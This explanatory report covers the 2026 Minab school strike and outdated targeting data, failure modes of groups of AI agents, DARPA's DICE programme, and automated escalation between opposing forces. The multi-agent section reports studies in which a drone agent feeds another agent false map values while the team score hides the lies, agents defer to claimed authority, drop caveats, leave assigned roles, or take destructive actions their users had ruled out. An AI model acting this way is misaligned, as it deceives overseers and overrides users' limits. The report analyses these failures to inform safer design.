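On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign in Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab on a school day. As of July, it was still the deadliest reported strike of the war. The false signals at NORAD lasted for minutes, but the record that American officers relied on in Iran had been wrong for about ten years, even though an American analyst had noticed that the site had changed. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of this account comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

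### A naval base becomes a school

The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. The New York Times (2026) found in satellite images that a fence had gone up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post, in *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, dated the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found a play area in Google Earth imagery from 2017.

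In 2019 an American intelligence analyst flagged the changes using a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. A US official also said in the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) that one analyst had identified the building as a school, but that word did not spread far enough between agencies and the people who develop targets never knew.

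The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the office responsible for this entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which was more concerned with Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

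### From the database to the launch

The DIA's entry labelled the building a military target when it reached Central Command, where officers used the entry to create the coordinates for the strike. The New York Times attributes this to people briefed on the military's preliminary findings. Accounts differ on what the officers thought they were hitting. One person told the Washington Post that the target list identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

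Several checks could have caught the mistake:

- When DIA data are old, intelligence officers should compare them with newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Investigators did not know in March why nobody had done so.
- Human reviewers normally look over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
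- Commanders can order "target vetting", an optional check of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command ordered it.
- The Pentagon keeps a "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the office that updated it, told the Associated Press that the list was well known to be out of date, and that the work stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff.

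In July, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, published by CNN, reported that senior commanders had bypassed software warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, and had approved the strikes anyway. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were in the platform used to develop targets. If this is right, the March account, in which people failed to check old data, understated the commanders' responsibility. It is unclear from the reports whether the Minab entry had its own alert or fell under a more general warning. They also do not identify the person who approved the target, a decision that normally requires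 at least a three-star commander.

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on the morning of the strike. When the news reached the school, staff telephoned parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the strike happened at around 10:45, but a father who lost two sons told the Washington Post that he arrived at 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit. According to Just Security, between 170 and 264 pupils were present.

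### The death toll and the missing report

Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182. A UN fact-finding mission put the toll at more than 150, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has the best-documented count. It spent months confirming identities, named 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian officials said at least 175. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a reprinted CNN report, gives 182, which matches the 168 children and 14 adults that Cohen attributes to Iranian state media. But the Associated Press reported 168 as state media's figure for all the dead, so an outlet may have mistaken that total for the number of children.

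The military knew most of the basic facts within a week. According to Cohen's sources, the first two stages of its standard damage assessment had by then shown that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, DIA analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered that review. A US official told Cohen that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace this stage. The general submitted findings in April, and Central Command kept them for further work.

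In July, members of Congress called on the Pentagon to publish the findings of its investigation into the strike, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon meant to wait until after the midterm elections. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, after the elections, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Congress does not appear to have published findings of its own. President Trump has said of the strike, "I don't think it was us", whereas in 2021 the Pentagon accepted responsibility for a drone strike in Kabul less than a month after it killed ten civilians.

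The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, and described the school as clearly identifiable. Showing that the strike was an honest mistake would not settle whether it was a war crime. Bo (2026) explains in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness or intent.

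The secrecy also kept commanders who were still launching strikes from learning what the service members involved had told investigators, because Central Command "locked down" the interviews. Sagan found that secrecy hindered learning in the nuclear forces too.

### What part AI played

American planners used Maven, Palantir's targeting software, in the campaign, with Anthropic's language model Claude built in. According to the Washington Post, Maven suggested targets, issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder reports that Maven and Claude together suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times describes a smaller role for Claude, reporting that it helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not create targets directly.

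Sources disagree about whether any of this software helped to select the school. Officials told the New York Times that investigators had considered AI and that human error was the more likely cause. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the site had probably been on a target list already, because the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) calls AI's part in the strike unclear but also writes that the site had been put on an "AI-generated target list", citing Central Command's preliminary assessment. The New York Times's account of the preliminary findings does not include this claim. More recently, O'Connor wrote that several media reports, citing American officials, blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

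Human error is the better-supported explanation for the wrong label. The building had changed use by 2016, and Claude was added to Maven only in late 2024. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes earlier American targeting mistakes, including a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people. But even if people created the outdated entry, Maven could have ranked it or supplied its coordinates. The officials who played down AI's role spoke less than two weeks after the strike, before the investigation was finished. Only the full report or Maven's logs could show what the software displayed to the officers who approved the target.

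Maven's known weakness at recognising objects probably does not explain the strike. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. At Minab the missile hit the building on the list, and the mistake was about what the building was used for.

AI might have prevented the strike. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and a program that compared old and new satellite images could have detected the walls and entrances. But reviewers usually request that comparison only after they notice something odd, according to Albergotti. This makes the program much less useful for catching changes that reviewers have missed. Nobody knows whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab.

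### How much time there was to check

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At exactly 1,000, that is one every 86 seconds. The time available for each target depends on how many teams share the list. With *n* teams, *H* hours and *N* targets, the average number of minutes per target is

$$m = \frac{60\,nH}{N}$$

Ten teams would have had about 14 minutes per target, though ten is an assumption because the Pentagon has not published how many teams checked targets. The school was probably not chosen that day, since Albergotti's sources describe the compound as a deliberate target, which planners select in advance. If the same ten teams had spent the previous 48 hours rechecking the list, they would have had about 29 minutes per target.

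Either would have been long enough for an internet search. Lack of time alone is therefore a weak explanation, unless there were far fewer than ten teams or they had much else to do, which they may well have had. Planners added hundreds of locations to the list in the weeks before the war, and three people familiar with vetting told the Washington Post that older targets may not have received a fresh check. If AI contributed without being used on the Minab entry itself, it most plausibly did so by adding to this workload, because software that makes it possible to strike 1,000 targets in a day leaves people with 1,000 targets to check.

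The pace fell after the first day. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, about 460 a day. The White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days, or roughly 290 a day after 11 March. So the pressure was greatest at the start, when commanders were working from the oldest lists.

Attacking more targets also means acting on more of the errors already in the data. If one entry in 1,000 had become a civilian site since the last check (an invented rate), a campaign against 13,000 targets would include 13 such sites. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions. He thought the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards.

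### A data error or an interaction effect

There is a good case for calling Minab an ordinary data error, because testing the database alone, by comparing a sample of entries with recent images, would have revealed it. The weakness was already known, since GAO had criticised the database in 2020. A similar error occurred in 1999, long before today's AI, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used old maps and mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

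At Minab, an analyst saw that the site had changed and recorded this in a tool, which kept the record. But the database passed on its outdated entry, and the missile flew to the coordinates it was given. Several offices could each have assumed that another had checked. The correct information was in the American intelligence system for seven years, and the strike happened because it did not reach the people who needed it. In Leveson's terms, the targeters' model of the site no longer matched reality, and the feedback that would have corrected it went elsewhere.

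On balance, this looks like a data error that went uncorrected because the parts of the system were badly arranged. It is a weaker example of an interaction effect than the NORAD alarms of June 1980 or the invented air base case. Unlike the battery at the air base, the American platform apparently detected a problem with its data, and it displayed a warning. The commanders decided under pressure to go ahead, and hidden interactions are not needed to explain that decision.

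### What connecting the databases would change

Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that linking the systems and adding more AI would reduce such errors. With a link, the analyst's 2019 note could have been attached automatically to the building's identification number, and anyone who opened the target file would have seen it. An automatic comparison with a public service such as Google Maps could have flagged the site for a person to check. AI agents like those of the Pentagon's Agent Network might find such conflicts even without a purpose-built link.

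The same connection would also spread mistakes. Suppose two databases are each wrong about what a building is for in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same building only once in 400 cases, and a mistake in one will usually show up as a disagreement. If one database copies from the other, both will be wrong once in 20 cases, and they will always agree. An officer who checks one against the other will then mistake the copy for independent confirmation. This is a common-cause failure, and it is harder to notice if the copy shows the date of the transfer instead of the date of the original observation, because an old label on a naval base would then look recent.

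False entries could protect targets too. If software automatically removed every site that a public map showed as a school, an enemy could hide a missile store by adding a school to the map.

A safer link would keep both entries, with their sources and dates, and flag the discrepancy instead of overwriting the older entry. For a planned strike on a fixed building, it could also put the target on hold until someone had resolved the discrepancy. Bo writes that AI targeting platforms already have functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks. But if CNN's sources are right, commanders at the start of the Iran war bypassed such warnings, so a link that only added another warning might not have prevented the strike on the school.

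## How groups of AI agents fail when each agent works

AI agents could carry warnings like the analyst's note about the Minab school to the offices that need them. But each agent also rewrites what it receives, weighs it against other reports and acts on the result. A group of agents can fail in these exchanges even when each one does its own job well.

In most teams of AI agents today, a central program or supervising agent splits a job into parts and gives each part to an agent with its own instructions and tools. One agent's output then becomes the next one's input. The messages may be ordinary prose or structured data. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) notes that neither format guarantees that the receiver understands what the sender meant.

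In a hypothetical army brigade, a sensor agent describes drone footage, an analysis agent interprets it, and a planning agent proposes moves to the staff. Each unit also has a logistics agent that orders trucks and fuel. At 06:10 the sensor agent reports six trucks at the north end of a bridge, but adds that cloud hid half the road and that the trucks could be civilian. By evening, an air-defence battery 30 kilometres away has run out of fuel for its generators, although no agent has broken down and no enemy has interfered.

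*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures into three classes. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. This class includes clashes between the agents of enemy forces. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways people do not want, as when the pricing software of rival shops keeps prices high. Most of the brigade's trouble is miscoordination because its agents serve one commander, but some is conflict because its units compete for fuel.

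Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured all these kinds of failure in small simulations of offices, markets and other workplaces (*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*). They ran most set-ups three to ten times. The models they name are GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all far behind the best models of late 2026.

### Meaning that drifts as agents hand it on

The brigade's analysis agent shortens the sensor report to "six trucks, probably military, at the bridge". The planning agent, whose instructions call for clear options, calls them "an enemy convoy" and recommends sending all supplies by the longer southern road. Each version is a fair summary of the one before, but the recommendation no longer mentions the cloud or the possible civilians.

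Huang and colleagues tested this kind of drift with a chain of three agents that turned a technical report into an advertisement. An "engineer" interpreted the report, a "designer" wrote the advertisement from that interpretation, and a "product manager" polished it. Only the engineer saw the report. GPT-5 compared the advertisement with the report and scored the drift from 1 (accurate) to 10 (fabricated). Across five products, with three runs each, the average score was 6.4, a level at which the advertisement leaves out important limits. Of 61 errors, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations, and five were misrepresentations or fabrications.

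One report concerned a phone whose makers advised against using it at the beach or in a pool. The engineer kept this warning, but the designer dropped it. The manager, who had never seen the warning, called the phone ideal for adventurers.

An advertisement is supposed to flatter the product, so these scores probably overstate how much an intelligence report would drift. The researchers did not have one agent write the advertisement straight from the report, so they cannot say how much of the drift came from the handovers. The pattern of omissions is more relevant to armed forces than the scores are, because every summary for a commander leaves things out and caveats are easy to cut.

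Meaning can also get lost inside one agent. When a long task fills an agent's working memory, software condenses the earlier part, which can delete an instruction such as "confirm before acting". *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions their users had ruled out.

The simulation closest to a military task had two drones explore a grid. One had the full map and told the other what each square was worth. The instructions ranked the team's score above the drone's own. In eight runs, 72 of the 128 values the first drone reported were false. In the run Huang and colleagues print in full, the lies steered the second drone to less valuable squares and left the best ones for the first. The pair still earned the highest possible team score in every round, so someone watching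 only the score would not have noticed the lies.

### Deferring to a majority or an apparent authority

The brigade's staff ask for more opinions on the trucks. Two more analysis agents read the shortened report and agree that the trucks are military. Another agent checks the footage and finds an aid agency's markings. The planning agent now has three votes to one and keeps its recommendation.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of majorities by having ten agents assess a false story about a revolutionary battery. Seven searched popular outlets, which were full of the story, and three checked specialist sources, which showed that the scientists had withdrawn their paper. After five rounds of discussion, a summarising agent gave the final verdict, and it called the story true in six of ten runs.

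In another test, a moderator choosing between two remedies for an overheating phone mostly picked the one with more supporters, whether it was right or wrong. Seven analysts who had read customer reviews wanted to slow the processor, while three engineers who had found a software bug wanted to patch the bug. The moderator's instructions favoured the engineers' remedy at the start, but it sided with the analysts in all four runs. When seven engineers faced three analysts and the instructions favoured the analysts, the moderator switched to the engineers in three of four runs.

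Following a majority is sensible when its members judge independently. If seven agents are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right about 87% of the time. If all seven rely on one summary, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. The agents in the phone test also relied on shared evidence, as did the three whose votes overrode the footage in the brigade.

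Apparent authority had an even stronger effect. Five agents in a chain planned treatment for a patient with severe pneumonia. One followed the clinical guidelines and proposed the correct plan, a combination of drugs. The next played a senior doctor with strong biases and proposed a single drug. The last two agents were an auditor and a summariser. The final plan was right in all ten runs when their instructions did not mention the doctor's standing, but wrong in all ten when the instructions called the doctor highly experienced. Those same instructions also warned that authorities can be mistaken.

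### Keeping to outdated instructions

At 07:00 the brigade commander accepts the recommendation and orders all supplies onto the southern road until further notice. At 09:00 the trucks leave the bridge, and a patrol confirms that they belonged to an aid agency. The planning agent receives the patrol's report but keeps the supplies on the southern road, because nobody has withdrawn the order.

Huang and colleagues gave a similar problem to teams of three agents that managed an investor's money. The teams had to protect the money first and follow the investor's strategy second. In six runs, the strategy was to put 90% of the money into one company and never sell. News then broke of an accounting scandal, a collapsing share price and a halt in trading. In the other six runs, the investor was waiting for a takeover that the news soon ruled out.

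Only one of 12 teams changed course early. Seven sold late and four never sold. The takeover runs are weaker evidence because the agent that analysed the market also misread bad news as good, so those teams had two problems.

Whether the teams that held on had failed is debatable. The investor had ordered them not to sell under any circumstances, and an agent that dropped such an order on its own judgement would alarm many commanders. Stopping to ask would have avoided both the loss and the disobedience.

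A further experiment suggests that agents in a chain may not ask for clarification when a request is unclear. GPT-4o received four such requests, including a trip to "Springfield" (there are many) and an order for 100 Apple shares that did not specify buying or selling. When it worked alone, it asked for clarification or pointed out the problem every time, by the researchers' count. As the first agent in a chain that booked travel or placed trades, it did neither in three runs of each request, and instead picked a Springfield and bought the shares.

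This is the paper's most direct evidence that a model can behave well alone and badly in a group. But in the chain, GPT-4o also had a role and a product to deliver, and the role alone might have stopped it from asking. A fairer comparison would have given the lone model the same role with no agents after it.

### Competing for shared resources

The southern road is long, so the brigade's logistics agents order extra fuel as a reserve. Their combined orders exceed what the depot can supply, and its software cuts every order. The battery's agent had ordered only what the generators needed, so the cut leaves the generators short of fuel.

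Huang and colleagues had five agents share a computer with 20 units of capacity. Each could request between 2 and 8 units per round. If the total *R* went above 20, an agent that requested *r* received only

$$g = r\left(\frac{20}{R}\right)^2$$

If all five agents ask for 4 units, each gets 4. If one asks for 8, it gets about 5.6 and the others drop to 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets 2, and half the capacity is wasted. Under this rule, an agent that cares only about its own share does best by asking for the maximum, whatever the others do.

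The researchers tried three sets of instructions. One put the agent's own work first, one put the shared limit first, and one gave no order of priority. The agents overloaded the computer under all three, but the overload was less severe when the instructions did not put the agent's own work first. The result shows that telling agents to care about the group helps, but does not reliably overcome a rule that rewards greed.

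Competition also produced something close to collusion. Three agents needed the same processor, and an agent that finished a job could move another to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent promoted the third over the second, sometimes stating that it wanted an ally. The rules encouraged this choice, because the second agent was already next in line and promoting it would have changed nothing. The choice could still leave the second agent without enough resources to run its own job. A military supply system that lets units trade priority could have the same problem.

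### Which safeguards helped

The paper tested only a few remedies:

| Safeguard | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the biased doctor's seniority | 10 wrong plans in 10 runs | 0 in 10 |
| Having the summarising agent propose compromises | 1 group in 3 reached the agreement threshold | 3 in 3 |
| Putting the shared limit first in the instructions | Severe overload | Milder overload |
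| Charging $80 to promote another agent in the queue | Two agents tended to shut out the third | Shorter alliances and fewer failures |

The compromise result comes from agents that represented three communities with clashing customs and had to plan a festival together. The agent that proposed the compromises also scored how well the groups agreed, which weakens the result.

Huang and colleagues conclude that instructions to individual agents are often not enough, and that designers should change the rules under which agents interact. Their results on shared capacity support this. The medical test is a partial exception, because one change to two agents' instructions removed every error. Huang and colleagues also recommend three measures they did not test: preserving minority opinions, setting a level of evidence at which agents must reconsider a plan, and having a person compare the final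 product with its source.

All the rates are rough estimates. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with any true failure rate above about 69%, and three in three with any rate above about 29%. The difference between ten failures and none is still far too large to attribute to chance.

### Whether safe agents make a safe group

In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti and colleagues propose that even perfectly aligned models (each doing what people intend) can fail together once feedback and shared incentives dominate their behaviour. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim in *Agentic Microphysics* and give the example of agents that would never spread a falsehood alone but amplify one as a group. The two papers share authors and a laboratory, so neither independently supports the other, and *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* offers no experiments of its own.

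The claim that groups of safe agents can fail is plainly true as a statement about what is possible, since two simple programs shot down a friendly plane in the invented air base example. How much the claim explains depends on what counts as a safe agent. If an agent only has to pass its tests alone, groups of safe agents can clearly fail, and GPT-4o's behaviour in the booking chain may be an example. A stricter definition would require an agent to relay every caveat, ignore empty claims of authority and ask when an order is unclear, whoever else is involved. Groups of such agents would fail much less often, but nobody could confirm that an agent met this standard without testing it in groups.

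Even if every agent were strictly safe, the brigade could run short of fuel. Each logistics agent had a good reason to keep a reserve, and none could see the others' orders. Preventing the shortage requires changing the depot's rules or what the agents can see. Adding a supervising agent is less certain to work, because a supervisor built on the same model may make the same mistakes as the agents it supervises.

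### How far the results apply to military units

An office simulation is a reasonable comparison for much of the Pentagon's current use of agents, because GenAI.mil mainly supports office work. It is a weaker comparison for teams that handle warnings or targets. Huang and colleagues' results come entirely from simulations, and Pierucci and colleagues argue that a simulation supports strong causal claims only once researchers have compared it with evidence from real use. Military units also differ from offices in ways that could make these failures rarer or more common.

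Military doctrine should reduce drift. Armed forces use fixed report formats, and software could reject any report that lacked a source, a time or a level of confidence. Doctrine also teaches officers to state the purpose of an order so that subordinates can adapt when the situation changes. Stating the commander's intent in an agent's instructions may not be enough, however, because most of the trading agents held on too long even though they had been given the purpose of protecting the investor's money.

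Ranks have mixed effects. A headquarters can settle a dispute over fuel by deciding who gets it, which the five agents with the shared computer could not do. But military messages carry the sender's rank or office, and the safeguard with the best result in the table was leaving that information out. A force could hide the sender's rank from agents that check reports and show it only to agents that carry out orders. This would not help if the style of a message revealed the sender's rank.

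Rehearsal may be the biggest advantage military teams have over the simulated ones, which had never worked together. Agents could run the same exercise thousands of times overnight, with old orders and false reports mixed in. However, the results might no longer hold after a change of model or a reworded instruction, and even a huge number of exercises would leave some combinations untried. In war, an opponent would also feed the team false reports on purpose, which most of these simulations did not include.

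### DARPA's attempt to make groups predictable

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has begun a programme on this problem. Its June 2026 call for proposals, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, describes the central planner in today's agent teams as a bottleneck whose failure can disable the whole team. It adds that agents often invent missing information instead of asking for it and lose track of their roles during long missions.

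DICE would do without the central planner and give each agent software called an adaptor. The adaptors would let agents divide a mission among themselves, perhaps by auction, and agree on one account when their reports conflict. They would also keep each agent in its role, for example through activation steering, which adjusts the numbers inside a model while it works out an answer. DARPA wants the group's behaviour to stay predictable and consistent with doctrine, but it also wants agents to discover new courses of action, which may surprise their own commander as well as the enemy.

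Capable agents may be difficult to keep in their assigned roles. In a simulated warehouse, Huang and colleagues gave one agent the job of packing goods that another agent fetched, and deducted points for waiting. Gemini 2.5 Flash left its role to fetch goods in nine runs out of ten, while the weaker GPT-4o-mini kept to its role in all ten. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if more capable agents do leave their roles more often, they will need more control.

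Agreement among agents has a limit too. DARPA points to consensus methods that keep working when some members are faulty or hostile. In the classic form of the problem, a group of *n* members can tolerate *f* bad ones only if

$$n \ge 3f + 1$$

A group of ten agents can therefore tolerate three compromised ones. In the test with the battery story, seven of the ten agents were honest but wrong. A consensus method can stop a few compromised agents from misleading the rest, but it cannot correct a majority that has read the same inaccurate report.

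DICE is at an early stage. Proposals were due on 25 August 2026. Current experiments with decentralised coordination involve fewer than 50 agents on simple missions, according to slides by the programme's manager (Jha, 2026, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*). The final phase is to simulate up to 100,000 agents, according to The Debrief's *DARPA Wants to Build an Army of 100,000 AI Agents*. The programme is limited to simulation and excludes real-world deployment, according to DARPA's web page, *DICE*. The call for proposals, the slides and the web page contain plans but no results.

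Jha proposes measures that include how often missions succeed, how long a group takes to recover from losses, and for how many steps an agent keeps to its role. Success rates alone would not reveal a failure like that of the two drones, which earned a perfect team score while one was giving the other a false map.

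## How automated forces on opposing sides can escalate

The agents in DARPA's programme would all belong to one side, so a single commander could order them to stop. When opposing states both use automated systems, each can switch off only its own, and may fear that doing so would leave it defenceless.

Two hypothetical states patrol a disputed strait with unmanned boats that carry radio jammers. When either side's software detects jamming, it responds with jamming 20% stronger so that its own signals get through. One evening a faulty transmitter on one boat emits a burst of noise. The other side's software responds to it, and the two sides then keep responding to each other, once per second. After 20 seconds the jamming is 38 times as strong as the original noise. It now blinds a coastal radar, and the officers in charge of the radar know that an air attack often begins this way.

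Writers on military AI call such a loop a flash war if it starts or widens a conflict before people can understand or stop it. The noise from the faulty transmitter was accidental escalation, in which one side intensifies a conflict through an act it did not intend. The software's responses to jamming were inadvertent escalation, in which one side's deliberate act provokes a response it did not expect. Each state had deliberately set its software to respond to jamming, but neither expected where this would lead.

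No recorded war has started or widened because automated forces escalated against each other, but some of the equipment for such a war exists. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes that many drones and other weapons have fully automated engagement modes. In a 2018 piece for CNAS, Scharre reported that Chinese military academics were already speculating about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he asked how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed, and said that nobody had a good answer.

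### The feedback loop in numbers

A simple model has two sides that take turns. Side A's next action is *a* times as strong as B's last one, and B's next action is *b* times as strong as A's last one. If activity starts at level $x_0$, then after *n* exchanges, each with one answer from both sides, it has reached

$$x_n = x_0\,(ab)^n$$

Activity grows if *a* times *b* is more than 1 and dies away if it is less. Twenty steps make ten exchanges, so a start at level 1 leads to these results:

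| A's multiple | B's multiple | Product | Level after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 38 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 20 |

Whether a conflict grows depends on the multiple by which each side responds to the other's activity. If both multiples are 1.2, activity grows a hundredfold in 26 steps, which takes under half a minute at one step per second but almost four weeks at one step per day. The length of a step therefore determines whether anyone has time to intervene.

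Escalation does not require either side to be aggressive. Suppose both try to match the other's actions exactly, but their sensors overestimate those actions by 20%. Each side then responds with 1.2 times the other's actual activity, and activity still rises to 38.

### Why neither side can test for stability alone

Side A's engineers might measure their own system's multiple at 0.9 and conclude that the system calms a crisis. The table shows that they could be right or badly wrong, depending on the other side's multiple. A state has good reasons to keep its multiple secret, because an enemy who knew exactly how its forces respond could exploit them. A software update could also change the multiple overnight.

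In this simple model, the crisis would still die away if both sides kept their multiples below 1. With more than one kind of action, even that is not guaranteed. Suppose A's system ignores drone flights but answers every cyber intrusion with two drone flights, while B's ignores intrusions but answers every drone flight with two intrusions. If A's engineers test their system against a copy of itself, an intrusion leads to two flights, which the copy ignores, and the exchange ends. The exchange also ends when B's engineers test their system this way. But when A's system faces B's, one intrusion leads to two flights and then to four intrusions, and activity quadruples with each exchange. The escalation comes from the interaction between the two forces, and only a test with both systems, or faithful copies of them, would reveal it.

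Real forces ignore small provocations, overreact to others, run out of ammunition and sometimes stop because one leader phones another, so their responses do not follow the model's fixed multiples. The model can show what a state would need to know about its opponent, but it cannot forecast a particular crisis.

An escalation loop could also form without automated weapons. In a fictional scenario published by the US National Defense University (NDU Press, 2018), the United States and China each have an AI system that advises commanders and cannot authorise lethal action. But China lets its system's advice directly trigger preparations in logistics, cyber operations, space and energy supply. These preparations are not lethal, but US analysts could easily mistake them for the first stage of an attack.

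### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The word "flash" comes from financial markets, where a loop of this kind has happened. On 6 May 2010, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. The program kept its sales at 9% of the market's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began reselling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster.

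FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes official findings that the futures then fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. An equally large sale had earlier taken more than five hours, because the investor did part of it by hand and used programs that also factored in price and time.

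At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price reached its low for the day at exactly that moment, according to the Institute for Financial Markets, and rebounded over the next 23 minutes.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* compares this crash with what military AI might do. It calls the high-frequency traders the "primary drivers", although the official findings start with the one large sale, which the fast traders then amplified. The crash is good evidence that programs can each follow their own rules and still produce a result none of their owners wanted, but it is much weaker evidence about war.

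During the 2010 flash crash, the exchange could stop all traders at once. Regulators later extended this power by making all American exchanges halt a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law concedes that no authority can do this on a battlefield, and suggests a treaty to create an equivalent, which a later section examines. Markets also contain people who buy when prices fall, which helps to end a crash, and exchanges can cancel trades the next morning. Neither remedy exists for a sinking ship or a missile strike.

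Comparison with the crash also overstates the danger in one respect. Trading programs all see the same price almost instantly and can act on it at once, but armed forces watch each other through patchy sensors, and their ships take hours to arrive. The comparison therefore fits cyber operations and jamming best, because both the signal and the response are electronic.

### RAND's wargame of 2020

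RAND, an American research organisation, used a game with human players to explore the problem in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia, with China on one side and the United States, Japan and South Korea on the other, all with large numbers of autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and used those settings to signal resolve.

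The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, published a step-by-step account of the game. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI adviser, but the carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic, and China only watched.

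Next, China's AI ordered one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China then escalated, using submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port and sinking an unmanned cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent unmanned aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The two allies considered this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on the two fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. When the game ended, the American side said it would next have considered striking China's aircraft carriers.

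RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of events suggests that misunderstanding mattered at least as much. The Americans had time to consider the lone destroyer and still could not work out what it meant. China may have seen unmanned ships and aircraft as low-risk targets because nobody would die, but its opponents treated the loss of these machines as a reason to kill a crew.

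RAND explained the outcome partly by who made the decisions and who or what was at risk. Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge and put machines at risk, while China did the reverse. RAND considers the first mix safer, since losing a drone creates less pressure for revenge. But that mix left Japan and the United States reacting to China, which chose when to escalate. In terms of the feedback model, one side can calm a crisis alone by lowering its own multiple, but its opponent may take advantage.

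Unmanned systems can make escalation more or less likely. They reduce the pressure to retaliate, but The Forge, an Australian defence website, warns that leaders may act more aggressively when fewer of their own people are at risk. RAND's game cannot show which effect is larger, because it was a single game about imagined technology and different players might have reached a different ending.

### Language models as opposing leaders

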